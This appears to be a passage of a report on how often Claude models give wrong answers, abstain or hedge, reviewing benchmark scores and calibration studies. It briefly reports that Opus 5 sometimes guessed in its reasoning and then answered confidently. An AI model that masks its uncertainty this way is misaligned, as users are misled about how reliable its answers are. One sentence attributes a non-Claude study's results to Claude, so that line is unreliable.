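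A grader sorts the replies into correct, incorrect and unsure, with "I don't know" counting as unsure. Anthropic then calculates a net score:

net score = share correct − share incorrect

This is the scoring rule above with c set to 1, so a model gets the best net score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Different behaviour can produce the same score. A model whose answers are 60% correct, 25% incorrect and 15% unsure has a net score of 35 points, and so does one whose answers are 45% correct, 10% incorrect and 45% unsure.

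Anthropic used 100Q-Hard and the three grades as early as its 2024 model card for Claude 3. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of 100Q-Hard correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. That is an increase of about half, although the summary describes it as nearly double. These figures don't show how often Mythos Preview guessed. Its net score could be anywhere from about 20 points, if all its other replies were wrong, to about 60, if it declined every question it couldn't answer.

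Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so at most 21.5% of the model's replies were wrong, and that many only if the other 78.5% were right. The score is slightly below that of Claude Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above those of all other Claude models.

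According to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score barely changed, so the two increases must have been about the same size. If the models know the same things, the extra answers were right about half the time, which is the break-even point when c is 1. When c is 3, each pair of one extra right answer and one extra wrong answer would lose 2 points. The change would do no harm in a pub quiz, but it would make the model worse for someone checking a drug dose. Alternatively, Mythos 5.1 may know more than Mythos 5 and guess more on the questions it doesn't know.

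None of these tests measures how Claude arrived at an answer. When Opus 5 gave a confident answer after reasoning that read like a guess, a grader using these three categories would have marked that answer like any other.

### From Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the full test in November 2025. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero when it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 in the next two places.

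Claude's scores have since risen a lot. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis had scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 26, second to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Claude Opus 5 second.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

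The denominator is every question the model didn't get right. If partial answers add nothing to the net score, the rate follows from the two figures that the company gives for its leading models:

hallucination rate = (accuracy − net score) ÷ (100 − accuracy)

The table uses this formula for the last two columns.

| Model | Results from | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
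|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 4.8 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 26 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 37 | 61% | 24% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026, v1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026, v1.1 | 48 | 66% at most | 18% at most | 53% at most |

Version 1.1, from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the last two models would probably have scored higher on the original test. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

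Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got 68 right and 22 wrong and did not answer the other 10, so about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate of 69% is the 22 wrong answers divided by the 32 questions it didn't get right. Someone reading an answer from Claude needs the share of answers that were wrong, because they already know that Claude chose to answer.

Artificial Analysis's scores for Claude are also well below Anthropic's. In August it gave 43 to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, while Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 was slightly above 57. Anthropic used only the 600 public questions, a tenth of the full set, but that would add a standard error of only about 3 points. Public questions can also leak into training data, but the 86 models Artificial Analysis compared on version 1.1 scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions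 than on the private ones. Differences in the instructions or grading may explain more of the gap. So may the safeguards, because Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place when they blocked a question. Scores from the two organisations shouldn't go in the same ranking.

### Does the hallucination rate measure a threshold for refusing?

Fable 5 had the best net score and accuracy of the models Artificial Analysis had tested but ranked 15th at avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, objects that the hallucination rate measures a model's threshold for refusing.

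A hypothetical example shows how much the threshold can matter. Three models know the same things and are perfectly calibrated. On a set of 100 questions, each is 100% sure of 40 answers, 60% sure of 30, and 20% sure of the other 30. The models differ only in how sure they have to be before they answer.

| Model answers when | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
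|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has any guess at all | 64 | 36 | 0 | 100% | 28 | −44 |
| It is more than 50% sure | 58 | 12 | 30 | 29% | 46 | 22 |
| It is more than 75% sure | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 40 | 40 |

The hallucination rate ranges from 0% to 100% even though the models are equally well informed and equally good at judging their own answers. The best threshold depends on the penalty, as the break-even rule predicts.

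The August results include a real example that is almost as extreme. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. This means it gave wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that knows very little can achieve this by declining to answer nearly everything.

Mollick's objection is right about comparisons like these, but the hallucination rate depends on how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as on the threshold. If one of the three models could tell exactly which 64 of the 100 questions it would get right, it could answer those and decline the other 36. Its hallucination rate would be 0%, with no loss of accuracy. A low rate can come from caution or from good discrimination, and we need to know the accuracy too to tell which.

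Directly comparing right and wrong answers avoids some of this confusion. Fable 5 got more questions right than Opus 5 and, even allowing for rounding, no more wrong. It therefore scores higher however heavily mistakes are penalized. A lower threshold for answering can't fully explain this, because answering more questions would not have reduced its errors. The two models' hallucination rates are nearly identical despite this difference because the rate divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, and Fable 5 had fewer of both.

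When one model has more right answers and also more wrong ones, the choice depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on version 1.1, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones, so it comes out ahead only if c is less than about half.

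### Do models abstain more when mistakes cost more?

Another way to separate a model's threshold from its knowledge is to change the penalty and keep the questions the same. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not with Claude.

Under the scoring rules in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, and "ABSTAIN" scored 0. The model also had to give a confidence level. The largest penalty was 100 points, and at that level a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

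The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question, and they lost many points on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were often wrong.

The researchers then replaced each model's decision with the break-even rule, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. The table shows some results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 points or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + c to make them comparable across penalties.

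| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the break-even rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The rule improved every model's score, so their stated confidence contained information that they weren't using when they decided whether to answer. But all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time. The rule can't make up for overconfidence, because a model that states 95% on answers it often gets wrong will still pass a threshold of 91%. The results were better on GPQA Diamond, where the models' stated confidence was more accurate. There, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's average score across all penalties from 0.252 to 0.320.

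The prompt may have contributed to the low abstention. In it, the researchers called the model "a careful expert test-taker" and told it to "provide your best answer", which sounds like a request to answer. In a second version, they added that the model should abstain if it wasn't confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the second version still included the request for a best answer.

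The results partly challenge Kalai and colleagues' proposal, since stating the penalty didn't stop these models from guessing. They don't quite test it, because the prompt never stated the threshold, and a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence. Kalai and colleagues also expect the benefit to come from developers building models to do well on the new scoring. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested finished models, whose developers had mostly been competing on the old scoring, and those models behaved much as one would expect from the incentive argument.

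*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that models don't use their stated confidence. In four models without reasoning, stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models gave similar results. In Google's Gemma 4, changing the activations associated with stated confidence also changed how the model abstained, so the two seem to share a cause.

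Both findings can be true. A model might always abstain on the 5% of questions where its stated confidence is lowest, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Its confidence would then predict which questions it declines, as Kumaran found, but it would not decline more questions when the penalty rose, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues found. If Kumaran is right that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, agreement between a model's percentages and its abstentions is to be expected, and is weak evidence that either is accurate.

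The closest evidence for Claude comes from Barkan and colleagues' experiment with programming contracts, in which the Sonnet models became more selective after failures. But a failure always cost $1, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have declined more contracts if a failure had cost $3.

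## Whether Claude's hedging tracks its errors

Most people never ask Claude to state its confidence as a percentage, so the only sign of doubt they get is in its wording, such as "I think" or "possibly".

Researchers can test whether a model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones, which is what readers most need to know. They can also test whether the hedges match the model's internal confidence, even if that confidence is misplaced. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a model that hedges everything it writes about medieval history may flag many of its errors without having any particular doubt about those answers. A model whose hedges match its internal confidence perfectly will still give a wrong answer without hedging when it is confident in that answer.

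### An answer can be faithful and wrong

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for how well a model's hedges match its internal confidence. The score uses two numbers for each claim in a reply. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the reply's wording. Confidence is the share of additional answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. They sampled 20 additional answers per question and used Google's Gemini Ultra to estimate decisiveness and identify contradictions.

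faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims in the reply

Suppose a model's answer is that an obscure composer died in 1741, and 13 of 20 repeated answers give the same year, so its confidence is 0.65. The table shows how three wordings would score, with made-up values for decisiveness.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He died in 1741." | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
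| "I think he died in 1741." | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| "I'm really not sure, maybe 1741." | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The calculation doesn't use the true year, so if the composer died in 1738, the second reply is wrong even though it is perfectly faithful. Anthropic asks for this kind of match in Claude's constitution.

Yona and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT models, but not Claude, on two sets of factual questions. They averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, which gives 0.5 to a model that always sounds certain. With a plain prompt, the models used no hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if unsure, they sometimes did, but often on answers they gave consistently. The best score was 0.70.

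Even 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that worded every answer as a coin toss would score 0.75. Its decisiveness would always be 0.5, which would differ from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. A model can therefore raise its score by hedging more, even if it is no better at choosing when to hedge. The researchers' plots of decisiveness against confidence are more informative, and they show only a weak correlation.

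### The first Claude models

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked whether hedged answers are wrong more often. In 2023, they gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models, including Claude 1, Claude 2 and the smaller Claude Instant. They varied the instructions, for a total of 125,244 queries.

With the plain prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt, though the paper's table gives 0%. This is weak evidence about ordinary conversation, because the prompt ended in "Answer:" after four lettered options, which invites a bare letter. When the instructions asked for a level of certainty, about 65% of answers expressed one. The hedges carried some information, since 68% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 47% of the answers worded as certain.

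These error rates combine all nine models, so we can't tell from them how often Claude was wrong when it sounded certain. The paper does report how often Claude used each kind of wording. Six of the nine models expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt. Claude 2 was more balanced, and Claude Instant hedged more than it expressed certainty.

Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges partly to preference training. An open reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers worded as certain 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. In the human preference data used to train it, which included a set released by Anthropic, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. That difference is small, and it doesn't show how Anthropic's current reward models score hedged answers.

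### What an unprompted test looks like

Asking a model to express its certainty changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) instead recorded the hedges that models used without being asked. It tested five open models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia, but no Claude model.

The researchers wrote 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a detail needed to answer it. For example, one complete question was which tribe Geronimo led. The incomplete version didn't name the chief, so the model had to guess or ask which chief the user meant. Two people marked each reply as right, wrong or declined, and recorded any hedges.

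The models hedged about 200 of the roughly 1,170 answers they attempted. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40% |

Claude's hedged answers were wrong considerably more often than its unhedged ones. But 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed them.

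When a signal is either present or absent, its AUROC depends only on how often it appears in each group:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

Here the shares are 24.7% and 11.1%, which gives about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, using a scale that also separates neutral from emphatic wording.

The incomplete questions were a harder test because answering one requires guessing what the user meant. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. They hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference small enough to be chance.

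The 75.3% depends on what counts as a hedge. The raters classed "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the errors labeled unhedged did contain a mild qualification. The raters agreed only moderately on these labels at first, then fully after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. The models also had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

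These results can't substitute for a test of Claude. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Google's earlier Gemma 3 27B was at 80.9%. Since two Google models differed by 20 points, Claude could easily fall outside the range.

Models can do even worse on questions with a false premise. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 and two small open models with questions about invented drugs. Of the answers that treated a drug as real, between 66% and 98% expressed no uncertainty about it.

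### Tests of later Claude models

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The models answered once with only the question as a prompt and once with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. A small language model trained on human ratings then scored how confident each answer sounded from its wording.

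| Model | ECE, plain question | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain question | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.196 | 0.616 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.528 |

When asked a plain question, both Claude models sounded far more confident than their accuracy justified. Instructing the models to express uncertainty in their wording helped both Claude models a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all. Sonnet 4's hedging had an AUROC of 0.818, the highest among the ten models and much higher than the 0.492 for its stated percentages on the same questions. So Sonnet 4 had useful information about its likely errors but mostly left it out of its wording until the prompt asked for it.

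It is less clear how much of this came from hedges, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as an answer with zero confidence when they calculated AUROC. If Sonnet 4's hedges didn't track its errors at all, but it declined 23% of the questions it didn't get right, its AUROC would still be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.616, the same as its score on plain questions. Declining 64% of them would give 0.818. The ECE figures leave out refusals, but they would still improve if the model declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Part of the improvement might therefore come from a greater readiness to say "I don't know".

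Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 appear to be the newest Claude models tested this way. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested them and three other models on 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging, many of them about operating one manufacturer's scanners. Opus 4.6 got 96.6% right when it had four options to choose from, but 61.1% when it had to write its own answer. Sonnet 4.6 got 58.4% when writing its own answers. In one case, it called a scanning technique GRAPPA, but this manufacturer's version is called ARC.

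Radau then checked whether hedges in the written answers predicted errors. The AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance level, for all four models that wrote their own answers. He concluded that users can't tell right answers from wrong ones by how confident they sound.

This is the most direct evidence available on Claude's unprompted hedging, and it is discouraging, but an AUROC of 0.50 has more than one explanation. Claude may have hedged right and wrong answers equally often, or it may have hardly hedged at all. If it had hedged 1% of its answers, and all of those were wrong, the AUROC would be only about 0.51. Those rare hedges would be worth acting on, even though most errors came without one. Mistakes in marking the answers would also pull the score towards 0.50, and the model that marked them disagreed with a human check about 10% of the time. The analysis was an afterthought in a study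 of something else, and it covers only one specialised subject.

Very little evidence exists on unprompted hedging in current Claude models. Tao and colleagues and Radau tested four Claude models between them, all of which Anthropic has since replaced. No published study appears to have measured such hedging in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Testers complained of overconfident claims from Opus 5, but their complaints don't show how often it made them. No one seems to have published the faithfulness score for any Claude model, although computing it requires only repeated answers and a judge.

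Radau spent about $14 on Opus 4.6 for the whole project, so cost is not much of an obstacle. The questions, scoring rules and code from *Wrong with Confidence* are public.

### Hedges in the reasoning

Hedges in Claude's reasoning are a much better guide to its errors. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, studied the summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning that Anthropic's API returns along with the reply. They counted hedges, such as "maybe", and signs of checking, such as "let me verify":

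hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges ÷ (checks + 1)

A summary with three hedges scores 1 if it also has two checks. If it has no checks, it scores 3, since the model apparently did not resolve the uncertainty.

Of 797 multiple-choice questions, 425 had a summary with no hedges, and Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.1% of those correctly. The researchers attributed three of the eight apparent errors to the answer key or the marking and four to ambiguous questions, leaving one clear mistake. They didn't check the answers marked as right in the same way, so the true accuracy could be slightly lower than this suggests.

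Sonnet 4.6 probably got most of the other questions right too, so AUROC is a fairer measure than the 98.1%. The ratio's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.84 on the three question sets. Stated percentages did better on all three, at 0.80 to 0.92, so the hedges were useful but not the best signal.

These scores are far above the 0.50 for hedges in Sonnet 4.6's written answers about MRI. The comparison is loose, because one study used multiple-choice reasoning questions and the other used free-text questions about specialised facts. But the difference fits what Anthropic found in Opus 5, which sometimes guessed in its thinking text and then gave a confident reply. Measuring how often this happens would require counting hedges in both the reasoning and the reply for the same questions.

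The method also depends on how a company summarises its model's reasoning. Only 7 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775 summaries had no hedge, so looking for hedge-free summaries would pick out fewer than 1% of its answers.

### Hedging on right answers

A calibrated model that says "probably" whenever it is 70% sure will be right in 70% of those cases, so a hedge on a right answer isn't always a fault. A hedge is excessive only when it conveys more doubt than the model has, or more than its past accuracy justifies.

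Models sometimes hedge too much. Yona and colleagues found models hedging answers that they gave consistently, and *Wrong with Confidence* found that 11.1% of right answers were hedged and 36% of hedged answers were right. The published scores for Claude don't separate excessive hedging from missing hedges, so any claim that Claude hedges too much rests on impressions.

Zhou and colleagues showed the harm of excessive hedging in experiments where people played a trivia game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Each version of the game had 50 rounds and 25 players.

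When Marvin's wording was always appropriate, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice in 66% of the affected rounds, but recovered to 98% once the wording improved. When Marvin instead sounded certain about five wrong answers, players made the right choice in 76% of the affected rounds and 86% of the time afterwards. False certainty therefore did less damage at first than excessive hedging, but its effect lasted longer. These players also began relying on hedged answers slightly more often (9% compared with 3%), although every hedged answer in their version was wrong.

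Hedges that are only roughly accurate may do little good if they make people reject right answers as readily as wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) had an AI partner hedge when its own estimates were uncertain. It hedged on 42 turns, 29 of them wrong and 13 right. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance, and their acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%. With so few cases, the sizes of these drops are very uncertain.

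### How readers interpret hedges

A well-chosen hedge can still fail if the reader misinterprets it. Before the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers, with the answers missing, and asked whether they would rely on each one or look it up. The table shows some of the results.

| Opening | Share who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
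| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| "I'm confident it's" | 92% |

People mostly agreed about the phrases at the extremes but split over those in the middle. Eleven of the 25 would rely on "I think it's" and fourteen would not, so whatever probability the phrase corresponds to in a model's answers, many readers will treat it differently. More people would rely on "likely" than on "very likely", but only three more, which suggests that readers don't reliably distinguish the two. The share of people who would rely on a phrase isn't a probability, since someone might rely on an answer they think is 60% likely to be right, while someone more cautious would look it up.

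Tao and colleagues also found wide variation when they asked people for numbers. They collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences, then discarded ratings far from the average that reliable raters gave for that level of confidence. Only 1,622 sentences kept three or more ratings. Careless raters explain part of this, but the researchers also think that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". The tool that scored Claude's hedges performed well on the 1,622 sentences, but people agreed about those, so its scores for more ambiguous wording are less certain.

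Plain statements, the most common wording, may cause the most misunderstanding. In the experiment with answer openings, people relied on plain statements 86% of the time, almost as often as on statements worded as certain (89%). *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted answers that a Qwen model gave from its own knowledge by their wording. Accuracy fell with the confidence expressed, from 79.9% for answers with phrases like "I am confident" to 41.7% for those with "I believe" or "likely" and 28.3% for those with "not sure" or "possibly". But two-thirds of the answers were plain statements, and only 58.7% of those were right. They were less reliable than the model's confident answers, though readers in the other study treated the two kinds of wording almost alike.

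A model could in principle use hedges in its own consistent way, and a regular user could learn what they mean. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, none of them Claude, do this. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence, again measured from repeated answers, over the sentences containing that phrase. They then compared the averages across 11 sets of questions.

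The averages for different phrases were close together and shifted from one kind of task to another. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ordered the phrases across tasks came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the rankings on different tasks was 0.88 with plain statements included and 0.27 without them. So a user who learned what "perhaps" meant in a model's answers about history couldn't safely assume it meant the same in the model's answers about medicine.

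Part of the difficulty is turning a number into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 but not Claude, predictions from an imaginary forecasting system and asked them to choose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice when the prompt was the same, but they sometimes chose a weaker phrase for a higher probability. The subject of the prediction, such as cancer or gambling, could also affect the choice. Giving the models the exact probability reduced the subject's effect but didn't fix the poor choice of phrases. If Claude has the same weakness, it could have an accurate internal estimate of its chance of being right and still choose a misleading phrase. Asking for a percentage would avoid that problem, but the percentage could still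 be wrong.
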